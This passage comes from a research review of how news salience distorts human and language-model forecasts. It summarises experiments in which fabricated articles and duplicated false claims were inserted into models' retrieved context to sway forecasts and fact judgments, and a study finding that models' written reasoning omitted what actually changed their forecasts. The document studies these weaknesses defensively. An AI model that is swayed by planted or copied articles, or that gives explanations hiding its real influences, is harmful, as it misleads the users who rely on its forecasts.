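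The category of dramatic causes also does not fully match the causes that news outlets overreport. Pachur followed the 1978 study in counting cancer as dramatic, and people rate it that way, but recent coverage of cancer is sparse compared with the number of deaths. A person who overestimated only the causes that news outlets overreport would not overestimate cancer.

### Discounting by source

People's estimates are less skewed than the coverage, and Pachur proposes that this is because people consider where their examples came from. Someone who can remember ten murders from the news and two strokes among relatives may disregard the murders, because news reports are a poor sample of how people die.

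All three datasets recorded how many deaths participants could recall from their own social circles. These counts predicted people's estimates even after Pachur adjusted for actual frequencies and media coverage, with a Bayes factor of 120. The Bayes factor for media coverage was 0.17, or about six to one against any link. Relying on acquaintances also makes sense, because deaths in people's social circles matched the true ranking somewhat more closely than media coverage did.

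The proposal fits the data, but none of the three studies tested it directly by giving participants the same examples with different sources and checking whether their estimates changed. People might also have learned the rough order of common diseases from school or a doctor, in which case they would not need to discount the news.

### How far coverage departs from the death statistics

US news coverage of deaths is still heavily skewed. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with articles about those causes in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of articles was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over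 18,000 times.

The figure for terrorism overstates the distortion. Acisu (2025) explains in the methodology notes that the counts include any article that mentions the relevant keywords several times. An article about terrorism in a foreign war counts, but the death figure includes only the 16 deaths in the United States. Articles on insulin prices likewise count towards diabetes. But these choices can't explain the overall pattern, and a check against more than 200 American news sources gave similar results.

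The three outlets have different politics but gave similar shares of coverage to each cause, so reading across the political spectrum would do little to correct a reader's picture of how people die. Our World in Data also cites a survey in which 33% of people who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. The survey correlates self-reported exposure with concern, so it has the weakness Bartels describes, and it again doesn't measure how likely people thought crime was.

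### News and household inflation forecasts

*Attention Allocation and Belief Distortions* (Ma, 2026), a Federal Reserve paper, studies American households' inflation forecasts. It uses a survey that interviews the same people twice, six months apart. At each interview, people predict inflation over the next year and describe up to two pieces of business news they have heard recently. Ma matched 40,362 pairs of interviews from 1990 to 2025 and measured forecast bias by comparing each prediction with a machine-learning forecast built only from data available at the time.

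People who mentioned unfavourable news at the second interview but not the first moved 0.278 percentage points further from the benchmark than otherwise similar people. Those who newly mentioned favourable news moved 0.301 points closer. The average gap at the first interview was about 3 points, so each effect was roughly a tenth of that gap. When people stopped mentioning unfavourable news, their bias didn't fall significantly.

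Newly mentioned bad news was associated with an increase in bias even when it wasn't about prices. The increase was 0.622 points for bad news about crime, unions or social issues, compared with 0.255 for bad news about inflation, although these estimates are imprecise. Mentioning more news had little effect once Ma accounted for whether it was good or bad. This is evidence against a simple effect of volume, but with a limit of two items per interview, Ma couldn't tell whether a person had seen one report or fifty.

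People who become pessimistic for other reasons may also remember more bad news. To address this, Ma used shifts in the tone of newspaper coverage, combined with differences in how likely various groups were to report bad news. The estimates were in the same direction but about eight times as large, and were significant only at the 10% level.

Ma also found that the tone of the news had no significant effect on people who reported the same mix of good and bad news at both interviews, and takes this as a sign that news affects forecasts only when people pay attention to it. But the estimated effect for this smaller group was larger than for the whole sample (−0.779 against −0.455) and was not significant because it was less precise, so the result is poor evidence that tone had no effect. The prominence of a story also varied with its content throughout the study.

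### What to expect from a reader with no memory for sources

If Pachur is right, people avoid much of the distortion in the news because they remember which examples they got from it. A reader without that memory should make the mistake that the 1978 study attributed to everyone. Even a small failure to discount news coverage would cause a large error. Suppose homicide causes 1% of deaths and receives 43% of the coverage. A reader who weights the true death rate at 90% and the coverage at 10% will estimate that homicide causes about 5% of deaths, roughly five times the true share.

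A language model has no social circle, and it may be unable to recall the source of much of what it learned in training. Its estimates from memory should therefore follow media coverage more closely than people's do. Researchers can check this by asking about causes of death or other events with good statistics. Retrieved articles differ because they usually come with an outlet's name and a date. If a model uses those labels to discount copies and sensational stories, removing the labels should make the salience effect larger. If the effect doesn't change, the model probably wasn't using them.

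The household study's findings could be tested in models by checking whether bad news on one subject raises forecasts of bad outcomes on another. For example, articles about a crime wave should not change a model's inflation forecast unless they contain information about prices. People's bias also persisted after they stopped mentioning bad news, and something similar can happen in agents that rewrite a running summary as they search. If an agent has already raised the probability in its notes, deleting the alarming article from the prompt may not undo its effect.

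In the newscast experiments, the viewers who knew most about politics argued back and changed least, which suggests that knowledge should offer some protection. A model should then be easiest to sway on subjects it knows little about. But new articles also ought to change its forecasts most on those subjects, so a larger response would not by itself indicate error.

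## Does more coverage push forecasts up?

A forecaster who reads the news should raise some forecasts and lower others, and over many questions the changes should roughly cancel out. If reading the news would predictably move a 20% forecast to 30% on average, the forecast should have been 30% from the start. The average should move only if the original forecasts were too high or too low overall, and then towards the share of events that happen. A researcher can therefore detect a general upward push by comparing a model's average forecast with and without news, without deciding how much each article should have changed the forecast.

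### Small models reading genuine news

Lu and Zhang ran this comparison on 500 ForecastBench questions from July 2024 to August 2025, two-thirds of them from Polymarket. They chose questions whose outcomes the news could plausibly help predict. Their archive held 17.4 million articles, and each search covered only articles a web crawler had saved in the 60 days before the forecast date. All three forecasters used small open models. The first used Qwen2.5-7B, the second used the same model told to rely on base rates and distrust speculation, and the third used Hermes 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from a different family.

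| Forecaster | News | Mean forecast | Brier score | Discrimination | Change in mean after five balanced articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | No | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.707 | |
| Qwen | Yes | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.722 | +0.036 |
| Qwen, cautious instructions | Yes | 0.39 | 0.184 | 0.744 | +0.070 |
| Hermes | No | 0.42 | 0.192 | 0.719 | |
| Hermes | Yes | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.750 | +0.029 |

With news, Qwen's average forecast rose to 0.49, though only 15% of the events happened. Its average without news was already more than twice that 15%, so informative articles should have lowered it.

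Discrimination improved slightly for both models, so the articles did contain useful information. Discrimination in the table is the probability that a model gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't, and guessing scores 0.5. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model can rank events a little better and still give nearly all of them too high a probability.

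The Brier score shows how much this upward shift cost, because it splits exactly into two parts:

Brier score = (mean forecast − share of events that happened)² + variance of (p − o)

Reading the news worsened Qwen's and Hermes's Brier scores almost entirely by raising their average forecasts. For Qwen, the first part rose from 0.032 (0.18²) without news to 0.116 (0.34²) with it, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the rise in its Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250. For Hermes, by the same calculation, the increase in the first part accounts for the whole rise.

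Lu and Zhang also found that the mean forecast rose with the number of articles that passed the relevance filter, from 0.20 with none to 0.46 with three to five. They see this as an optimism bias that grows with the number of documents. But this is only a correlation, and events with more relevant articles may be more likely to happen. Comparing the share of events that happened in each group would show how much of the difference was justified. The 0.20 mean is also well below the 0.33 that Qwen averaged without search. Either these events looked unlikely from the start, or the model treated an empty search as evidence against them.

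Some better evidence suggests that the number of articles matters. When Qwen made a separate forecast from each article and the system took the median, the Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222 with the same articles.

### Five balanced articles

Lu and Zhang's neutral-article control is their closest approach to a direct test of media salience. They reran each forecaster with five extra on-topic articles per question, written to give equal weight to developments pointing towards yes and towards no. The question, model and archive stayed the same, so the main difference was that the search could find more articles on the subject.

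All three average forecasts rose, by 0.03 to 0.07, and all three Brier scores got worse. Random variation is an unlikely cause. Rerunning Qwen on the same input changed its forecasts by 0.06 per question (the noise floor), but those changes go in both directions and mostly cancel over 500 questions.

The balanced articles raised forecasts much less than articles that took a side. In another condition, Lu and Zhang added five fabricated articles supporting yes, which raised the average forecast by 0.16 to 0.29. The balanced articles produced between a sixth and a quarter of that increase, so most of it came from the articles' claims rather than the added coverage.

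Fabricated articles give another estimate of the upward push. Those supporting "yes" raised Qwen's average forecast by 0.215, while those supporting "no" lowered it by 0.097. If the two sets were equally persuasive, half the difference, about 0.06, would be the upward push from adding articles, whichever answer they support. Qwen's average started near 0.5, so it had about as much room to fall as to rise.

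The balanced articles still aren't a pure test of salience, because a balanced article isn't always neutral. If an event has a 2% chance, a report that gives both sides equal weight makes it sound far more likely. Lu and Zhang give an example about whether Tether, which issues a dollar-linked cryptocurrency, would become insolvent in 2025. The "neutral" article reports subpoenas from two regulators and a past shortfall of nearly $1 billion in reserves, all of it invented. A reader who believed this should think insolvency more likely.

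If balanced articles pull forecasts towards 50%, they should raise low forecasts most. The cautious version of Qwen had the lowest average forecast and rose most. But it also received at most five articles per question, so the added ones took up more of its prompt. The rise of 0.03 to 0.07 therefore combines the effects of prominence and content, and the effect of prominence alone is probably smaller.

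Lu and Zhang also changed the publisher's name on the fabricated articles. The shift was 0.215 with major wire services, 0.212 with obscure websites and 0.214 with the outlets that appear most often in the archive. The publisher's name seems not to have affected Qwen's forecasts, although the summarising step may have removed some of the names first. Genuine articles also misled Qwen. Reports that President Zelensky had sent President Trump a letter of apology led to one badly wrong forecast, and coverage of a media deal between ESPN and the NFL led to another.

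### Where news helps and where it hurts

Larger models might read news more sceptically. Karkar and Chopra tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, 25 in each of six categories. Each model answered every question once without news and once with up to ten news snippets published before the question was posted. The table shows accuracy (the share of yes-or-no answers that were correct), averaged across the four models.

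| Category | Without news | With news | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 4 | 0 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 3 | 1 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 2 | 2 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 0 | 3 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 0 | 3 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 1 | 3 |

News appears to have helped forecasts in finance and hurt them in technology and entertainment, but each category had only 25 questions. A model that is right 60% of the time has a standard error of about 10 percentage points on 25 questions. Averaging four models reduces this error less than it would if the models were independent, because they all answered the same questions and read the same snippets.

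The largest drop was DeepSeek-R1's in entertainment, from 68% to 40%, a net loss of seven answers. Chance would produce a change at least that large, in either direction, less than 2% of the time if seven answers became wrong and none became right, but about 9% of the time if ten became wrong and three became right. The table also summarises 24 comparisons, a few of which would look striking by chance.

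I would not rely on the Brier scores in this study, because they don't fit the accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities matched its answers, the worst possible score would be 0.34, with every correct forecast at 50% and every wrong one at complete certainty. The model was asked for a "confidence", so it may have given its confidence in a "no" answer when the scoring required the probability of "yes".

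The study also can't show whether news pushed forecasts up, because accuracy scores don't show whether a forecast moved towards yes or no. In the three errors that Karkar and Chopra describe in detail, news moved the model towards yes on the questions about tariffs and the level of the S&P 500 share index, and towards no on the question about MATS applications.

### The tariff forecast

Karkar and Chopra present the question about tariffs on China as a case of a model giving too much weight to rumours, but they give two different accounts of it. In the main text, adding news changed the model's answer from no to yes, as section 1 described. In the full answers in the appendix, the model's answer was no both times, though its probability of yes rose from 0.12 without news to 0.42 with it. The two accounts probably come from different runs. The appendix dates the question to April 11, so the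 May headlines mentioned in the main text should not have been in the prompt.

In the printed version, much of the increase in the forecast looks reasonable. Without news, the model treated a tariff above 150% as an extreme measure that would probably take a geopolitical shock. The snippets reported that the rate had already reached 125% or 145%, depending on the source, after large increases in April. A rise from 145% to just over 150% is much smaller than the one the model had assumed.

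Raising the forecast from 0.12 to 0.42 multiplies the odds by 5.3. News of a 145% tariff could easily be five times as likely when the rate will soon pass 150% as when it won't, which would justify the increase. The tariff did not pass 150% by the deadline, but that alone doesn't make 0.42 a mistake. The case would be evidence of a salience effect only if the model had raised its forecast more after reading ten reports of the 145% rate than after reading one.

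### One added article and newer models

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, compared how genuine and fabricated articles affected forecasts by five newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20. In their main tests, on 183 share-price questions and 308 prediction-market questions, they put a fabricated article supporting one direction at the top of a set of five passages and compared the new forecast with the original one. On a further 57 share-price questions and 90 prediction-market questions, they put a genuine article that the system had not already retrieved in the same position.

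The genuine article changed 22% of the decisions about shares (up, down or too small to act on) and moved 17% of the market forecasts across 50%. The fabricated article, which made a targeted false claim, changed 64% of the decisions and moved 52% of the forecasts across 50%. The genuine article therefore had about a third of the effect of the fabricated one.

Some of that third is noise. Rerunning a share-price forecaster changed 18% of its decisions, and 7% of market forecasts crossed 50% when the added article never reached the model. Subtracting these figures leaves about 4 percentage points for a genuine article on shares and 10 on market questions, compared with about 45 for a fabricated article on either. The subtraction is rough because the figures come from different sets of questions. Genuine articles also contain real information, which ought to change some decisions.

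The test provides little evidence about the effect of coverage volume, because the models read five passages in every condition. The added article replaced another and took the most prominent place.

For 41 questions about shares, Zhang and Stadie also gave models two fabricated articles about large events pointing in opposite directions. The models then predicted larger moves, but not consistently upward ones. The share of forecasts too small to act on fell from 68% to 31%, and the median forecast nearly doubled in size. Conflicting events like these should instead leave a forecaster less certain, with an expected return close to where it started. The models mentioned the conflict in 83% of the written explanations, but none of the 614 explanations hedged about the direction.

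Average accuracy shows almost none of this. On the 183 share questions, accuracy was 48% without the fabricated article and 52% with it, a difference within the range of chance. But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it happened to point the right way. In Karkar and Chopra's study, overall accuracy also barely changed, from 64% to 62%, but many individual forecasts could still have followed the news.

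A model's explanation doesn't reliably show what influenced its forecast either. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes an experiment that removed genuine articles one at a time from the prompts of a small forecasting model. Of 1,303 removals, 460 changed the forecast by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those the written reasoning showed no change beyond sampling noise. Some of the 460 forecast changes may be noise too, since forecasts from Lu and Zhang's similar-sized model moved by 0.06 on average between identical runs.

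### Strong models with and without search

In tests so far, search has not made strong models' forecasts worse on questions that mostly resolve no and better on questions that mostly resolve yes. That pattern would appear if news raised their forecasts as much as it raised Qwen's.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five dates in each market's life. Search improved every model's overall score, even though only 27% of the markets resolved yes. It worsened scores in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date, and for seven of the ten models on politics. GPT-5.2's squared error on politics went from level with the market's to 48% above it. The politics result is only suggestive, because there were 30 markets per category and no confidence intervals.

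Wang and colleagues found that retrieval improved all eight of their models on 287 questions. On its own, this result would be weak evidence against an upward push, because 62% of the questions resolved yes. A model that raised its average forecast from 0.33 to 0.49 on such a set would improve its Brier score by 0.067 without any new information about individual events.

Their earlier questions, from March 2026, are more informative. On 300 Polymarket questions, of which 22% resolved yes, a news archive improved the forecasts of all three models tested. On 232 other questions, of which 63% resolved yes, it improved one model's forecasts and worsened those of the other two. If the archive generally pushed forecasts up, it should have helped more on the second set, where more questions resolved yes. But the two sets used different models and most of the differences are small, so these results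 don't rule out a modest upward push.

Forecasts moved in both directions in individual cases. Without search, the models in the later test gave a 60% to 83% chance that South Korea's central bank would hold its interest rate in July. After finding reports of a split vote and rising inflation, all of them dropped to 30% or lower, and the bank raised the rate. Four models went to 50% or higher with web search on whether India would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by mid-September, but no launch took place. Two of them cited a launch window that had circulated on social media and gave it more weight than a newer official estimate of late 2026 or later.

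On average, retrieval corrected the models' answers on 41 questions and misled them on 11. Accuracy on geopolitics questions fell slightly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to coverage that was mostly commentary and competing predictions. Such coverage adds volume but few facts, so it is a good place to look for a salience effect.

More searching doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that gains levelled off at about five article excerpts, for both a small model and a large one. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), GPT-5.4 made twice as many searches when it searched freely as when a quantitative model of the question guided it. Its Brier score was slightly worse with free searching, at 0.088 against 0.080, though the test had only 37 events. If extra articles keep raising the average forecast after they stop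 improving accuracy, that rise is hard to justify.

### Other explanations for a rise

The simplest alternative explanation is that the articles contain real information. *Forecast-Dojo*, by Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), provides the best support for this. They removed near-identical articles from an archive of 18.8 million and tested 12 models on 230 events. Research tools improved every model's Brier score. Most of the events had several possible outcomes whose probabilities had to add up to 100%, so a model could not have improved by raising every probability.

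The forecasts also improved most over intervals with more new evidence. The Brier score fell by 0.071 in the quarter of intervals with the most new evidence and by 0.007 in the quarter with the least. Ye and colleagues counted evidence from notes that other models had written, and busy periods bring more coverage as well as more facts, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of coverage from the effect of facts. They also selected events that the archive covered well.

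Leaked information from after the forecast date could inflate some of these gains. *AIA Forecaster* estimates that 1.65% of search results contain such leaks. If leaks were independent, an agent that retrieved thirty results would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one with a leak. But Wang and colleagues got about four-fifths of the gain from an archive of pages saved before the forecast date, so leaks can't explain most of the gain.

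Real information in the articles can't explain Qwen's result, because its average forecast moved away from the true rate. A tendency to answer yes might explain it. Qwen and Hermes both forecast far too high without any news, and a longer prompt full of discussion could strengthen that tendency. Asking the question in reverse would help test this. If articles about a resignation raise the model's forecasts both that the minister will resign and that the minister will stay, the model is answering yes more often. If they raise the first forecast and lower the second, they have changed its estimate of how likely the resignation is.

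This tendency varies between current models. On forecasts of research results, *rTaste* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave probabilities above the rate at which events occurred, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities below it. The tendency also can't explain the share-price results, where the choice was between up and down.

The way people choose questions may matter more. In section 2's example, coverage of a possible resignation doubled the odds that the minister would go. But people usually write a forecasting question about a minister because a possible resignation is already in the news. Among the ministers in such questions, the press might have discussed a resignation for 98% of those who left and 95% of those who stayed. The likelihood ratio is then 1.03, so the existence of coverage barely changes the odds.

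A model that still doubled the odds would raise nearly every forecast, and most of those events would not happen. The result would look much like Qwen's even if how often or how prominently the story appeared had no effect on the model. The cautious instructions stated that most such questions resolve no and that coverage discussing a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. With news, Qwen's average forecast was 0.39 under those instructions and 0.49 without them, but it also read fewer articles under the cautious instructions.

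## Do models count copies as confirmation?

Much of the extra coverage of a prominent subject is copies of the same reports, so experiments that add copies of a report to a prompt come close to measuring the salience effect directly.

### How much news is copied

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, looked for copies in a random sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. They counted two articles from different outlets as near-copies if the articles shared about 60% of the five-word sequences in their first 2,000 characters. By this test, 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The near-copies formed 12,243 groups, of which 62% covered only two outlets and 165 covered 11 or more.

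The researchers labelled 150 of the matched pairs by how the copying came about. The most common kind was wire copy (52 pairs), where a news agency such as Reuters or the Associated Press supplies a story to many outlets, which print it with few changes. In 40 pairs, two papers with the same owner had shared an article. Another 22 came from syndication, where an outlet licenses a column or broadcast item from another publisher, 8 reproduced the same press release, and one was an article republished on an aggregator site. The other 27 were false matches, mostly pages that shared standard text such as a login notice. Removing such text before the comparison raised the share of correct matches to 97% and left the overall figure at 18.9%.

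The true share is probably higher. The sample contained only about 28% of the articles in the collection, so for many pairs it included only one of the two articles. The program also detects copies only when their wording is similar. It caught 92% of reprints that the researchers had trimmed the way newspapers trim wire copy, but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded.

Journalists reword stories too. In a separate set of differently worded reports about the same events, two of the researchers agreed that 100 pairs were independent and that 63 came from the same source. They had picked these pairs for their similar titles, so the proportion may not hold for news in general. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) also points out that two articles can share a source for one claim and have separate sources for another.

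### Three copies of a false claim

To test how models respond to copies, Metales and colleagues wrote 80 false claims about invented people, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". They asked Llama 3.2, phi4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each claim was true. The first two are small models that run on a single computer. Each "report" in the prompt was the name of an invented outlet followed by the claim in one sentence. With no reports, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims.

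| What the model read | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Ten copies from ten outlets | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
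| Three wordings, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

Three copies changed Llama's answer from false to true on 52 claims and phi4's on 55, and neither model changed any answer the other way. This alone doesn't show that the models were wrong to change their answers, because three reporters who had each looked up a birthplace could easily write the same short sentence. Duplicates under different papers' names can therefore count as some evidence (see section 2).

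The two small models counted copies as confirmation even when the note told them that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. A model that used the note should have accepted about as many claims as after a single report. Llama accepted 0.74 of the claims and phi4 0.82, close to their figures without the note. This is a very large salience effect, in the sense defined in section 2.

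The number of outlets also mattered. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Llama was no more persuaded by three copies from one outlet than by a single report. Phi4 made the man's mistake, and its acceptance rose from 0.21 to 0.62.

Gemini Pro accepted 100% of claims that appeared in three different wordings and 76% of those that appeared in three identical copies. That is sensible if different wording suggests separate reporting, though a rewritten wire story would also be worded differently. Llama accepted more claims when the copies were identical. When the researchers attributed identical copies to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini Pro. Some suspicion is reasonable here, because three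 rival organisations would rarely publish the same sentence.

Gemini Pro was also the only model that followed the note consistently, but it overcorrected. It accepted none of the claims, although it had accepted 64% of them after a single report with no note, and it rejected true claims about invented people too. A false note saying the copies were independent didn't raise its acceptance, so it followed notes only when they gave a reason for doubt. A plain table listing the same wire-story number beside each report worked almost as well as the note for Gemini Pro, which accepted 1% of the claims, and better than the note for Gemini Flash (49%) and Llama (42%). Phi4 still accepted 88%.

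Much of this overcorrection comes from forcing the model to answer true or false. When it could also answer "unsure", Gemini Pro answered "true" to 11% of the claims after one report and "unsure" to the rest. With three copies and the note, it answered "unsure" to all of them, which is close to its result for a single report. The effect of copies was also much clearer with the third option. Three copies without the note raised "true" answers from 11% to 59%, while the rise in the two-way version, from 0.64 to 0.76, was within the range of chance.

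Gemini Flash shows a different weakness. It accepted 93% of the claims after one unverified report, so copies had almost nothing left to add.

### Why ten copies did less than three

Both small models accepted claims less often with ten copies than with three. Prompt length may explain this for Llama, whose acceptance fell to 0.40 when the three copies appeared among seven reports on other subjects, but not for phi4, which still accepted 0.93 of the claims in that test. Part of phi4's drop comes from counting answers that ran past the length limit as rejections. Without those answers, phi4 accepted 0.61 of the claims with ten copies, still far below the 0.90 it accepted with three.

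*When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much simpler task. Wang repeated a single word up to 30 times and measured the probability that a model would produce it next. Immediately after the repeated words, the probability rose with more repetitions and then levelled off. When the start of a new sentence, such as "The topic was", followed the repeated words, the probability rose and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, it peaked at 0.22 after three repetitions and fell to 0.07 after thirty.

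In 12 of the 13 models, the words' average probability peaked before 30 repetitions and then fell. Wang reports this drop in all 13, but measures it from each word's own highest probability to its probability at 30 repetitions, so the result can't be negative. Using related words in place of the repetitions didn't produce the drop, so it depends on exact repetition.

The judges in the copying experiment also answered in a new sentence after the repeated text, so the same process could have affected their answers. No experiment has shown this connection, and ten identical reports may also look suspicious. Either way, a test with only ten copies would have understated the effect of three copies on both small models.

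### Repetition against a more credible source

In the experiment with invented people, every report agreed. A claim is harder to judge when a weak source repeats it and a stronger source contradicts it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this case with 13 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model two tables about the same fictional person, building or organisation. The tables differed in only one detail, such as a date of birth. They then asked the model for that detail and offered the two values as answers.

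The researchers first measured how likely a model was to choose each value when neither table named a source. They then attributed the tables to different kinds of source and calculated

source preference = probability of the answer with sources named − probability of the same answer without them

The tables appeared in both orders because many models favour one position. Every model had a consistent ranking of sources, and 11 of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts.

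The researchers then strengthened the social media claim in three ways while a government table contradicted it. The last column gives the average size of the change in source preference, in percentage points, compared with one social media table.

| Support for the social media claim | Accounts | Times the table appears | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
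| Two accounts named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
| One account, with its table printed twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |

Naming a second social media account had little effect, and the models still preferred the government. Printing the same account's table twice made all of them prefer the social media claim, even though only one account was behind it. A rational reader would respond in nearly the opposite way, because a second account adds some evidence, at least if its owner didn't copy the first, and reprinting a table adds none.

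The likely reason is that adding a second name to the heading leaves the disputed value in the prompt only once, while a second printing makes it appear twice. A model that responds to how often a value appears, and hardly at all to how many sources support it, would produce these results. The effects of the two changes made separately add up to 36 points, close to the 34-point effect of making both together, so the number of sources and the number of printings seem to have almost independent effects.

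Few studies of language models separate prominence from evidence this clearly. The first two rows of the table contain the same facts from the same number of sources, but their results differ by almost 28 points. However, a model might read two names above one table as a joint record, which would be weaker support than two separate tables.

The reversal also reflects the weakness of the original preference as much as the strength of repetition. For Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, attributing the tables to a government agency and a social media account moved the answer only 3.4 points towards the government, while repetition moved it 33 points the other way. Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence them reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

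### Redundancy in retrieved documents

Two studies that used full paragraphs or documents seem to disagree about whether repetition matters. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, along with web pages on each side. He then gave four models up to ten paragraphs that opposed their initial answer, which were either distinct or rewordings of a single paragraph.

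Rewordings changed the answer more often than distinct paragraphs did in all four models. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 76.5% of the time with rewordings and 67.6% with distinct paragraphs, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 69.8% and 62.9% of the time. But when distinct paragraphs did change an answer, they needed fewer documents. For DeepSeek, the average was 1.5, compared with 2.0 for rewordings. These results may be compatible, because the averages cover only the answers that changed. If rewordings also changed some answers that were harder to change, after four or five documents, their average would go up.

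It is hard to say how wrong these responses are, because the questions have no agreed answer. Ten distinct web pages also vary in quality, so several versions of one well-argued paragraph might be more persuasive than a mix of good and bad pages.

In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested four models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 1,900 questions about fictional events. The models read one to five documents, all of which supported the correct answer. The documents were exact duplicates, rewordings of one document, or documents of different kinds, such as a news report, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry.

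Duplicating or rewording a document made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly after one document, 72.1% after five duplicates and 71.6% after five rewordings. With five documents of different kinds, it answered 87.8% correctly. This gain remained when the researchers excluded documents that explicitly stated the answer, so it probably came from seeing the same information expressed in different ways. The smallest model did gain about 3 points from two or three duplicates, but not from five.

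Ross and colleagues tested a different task, in which models had to find a fact that nothing in the prompt disputed. A second copy can't help much if the model has already found the fact or has failed to understand it. Copies might still have made the models more confident, but the researchers scored only whether the answers were correct. The large effects of repetition appear when a model must decide whether to accept a claim or which of two claims to prefer. Forecasting is closer to those decisions than to looking up a fact, because the articles don't contain the answer.

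### From accepted claims to probabilities

A true-or-false answer is a poor guide to how far a probability would move. If one report left a model 45% sure of every claim and three copies made it 55% sure, its acceptance rate would jump from 0 to 1, although its probability had risen by only 10 percentage points. Llama's acceptance rate rose from 0.06 to 0.71, so the copies moved many claims past some threshold, but the size of the change in probability is unknown.

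*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) compared LLMs' probability estimates with exact answers on 2,976 problems. Each prompt gave the starting probability that a claim was true and three reports from each of two sources. Any single report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how much reports from the same source shared errors and stated this in the prompt, so Bayes' rule gave a single correct answer.

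Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports when their errors were separate, but only one when they shared all their errors. At the two levels of shared error in between, they were worth 1.70 and 1.27 reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but 3 of their 5,952 answers.

Cheaper and older models did much worse. Three agreeing reports that shared all their errors should have counted as one, but Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports, Qwen2.5-32B gave them 3.4, and Gemma 3 27B gave them 5.5. With a starting probability of 50%, the correct answer is 65%, while these weights correspond to about 86%, 89% and 97%. GPT-6 Luna instead stayed too close to the starting probability.

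The best current models can therefore discount dependent reports correctly if they know how the reports are related. News articles don't provide this information in numbers. In a follow-up with 998 of the problems, Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, as one of four levels. Opus then overcounted modestly, giving three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 instead of the correct 1.70. Models may also overcount reports even when they recognise a shared origin. Shao and colleagues cite a study of medical claims in which models gave too much credit to several papers on the same trial and did not always use the connection when they recognised it.

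Prior knowledge should make copies less influential in forecasting than in the experiments with invented people. Metales and colleagues also tested false claims about facts the models probably knew. Phi4 accepted 7% of these claims with no report and 24% with three copies, a much smaller rise than for invented people. A forecaster that knows how rarely ministers resign can likewise draw on that knowledge, but it knows less about an obscure company or a new kind of event.

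The copied claim also usually differs from the event being forecast. When three newspapers repeat that an opposition leader has demanded a minister's resignation, a model that counts them as three confirmations should become more confident only that the leader made the demand, which the first report already left in little doubt. The forecast goes wrong only if the model also treats the repetition as evidence that the minister will leave office. The experiments above tested judgments of the copied claim itself, so they are more relevant to questions where that claim nearly settles the outcome, for example when the claim is that a company has already agreed to a takeover.

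Copies may be easier or harder to recognise among real articles than in the test materials. A full article may carry an agency credit that identifies it as a copy, which the one-sentence test reports lack. But in systems that summarise each article first, the summary can drop the credit while keeping the claim. The agent that Ye and colleagues built keeps a list of established facts, where it can record that several articles cite the same press release. This helps only if the agent detects the shared source when it reads the articles.

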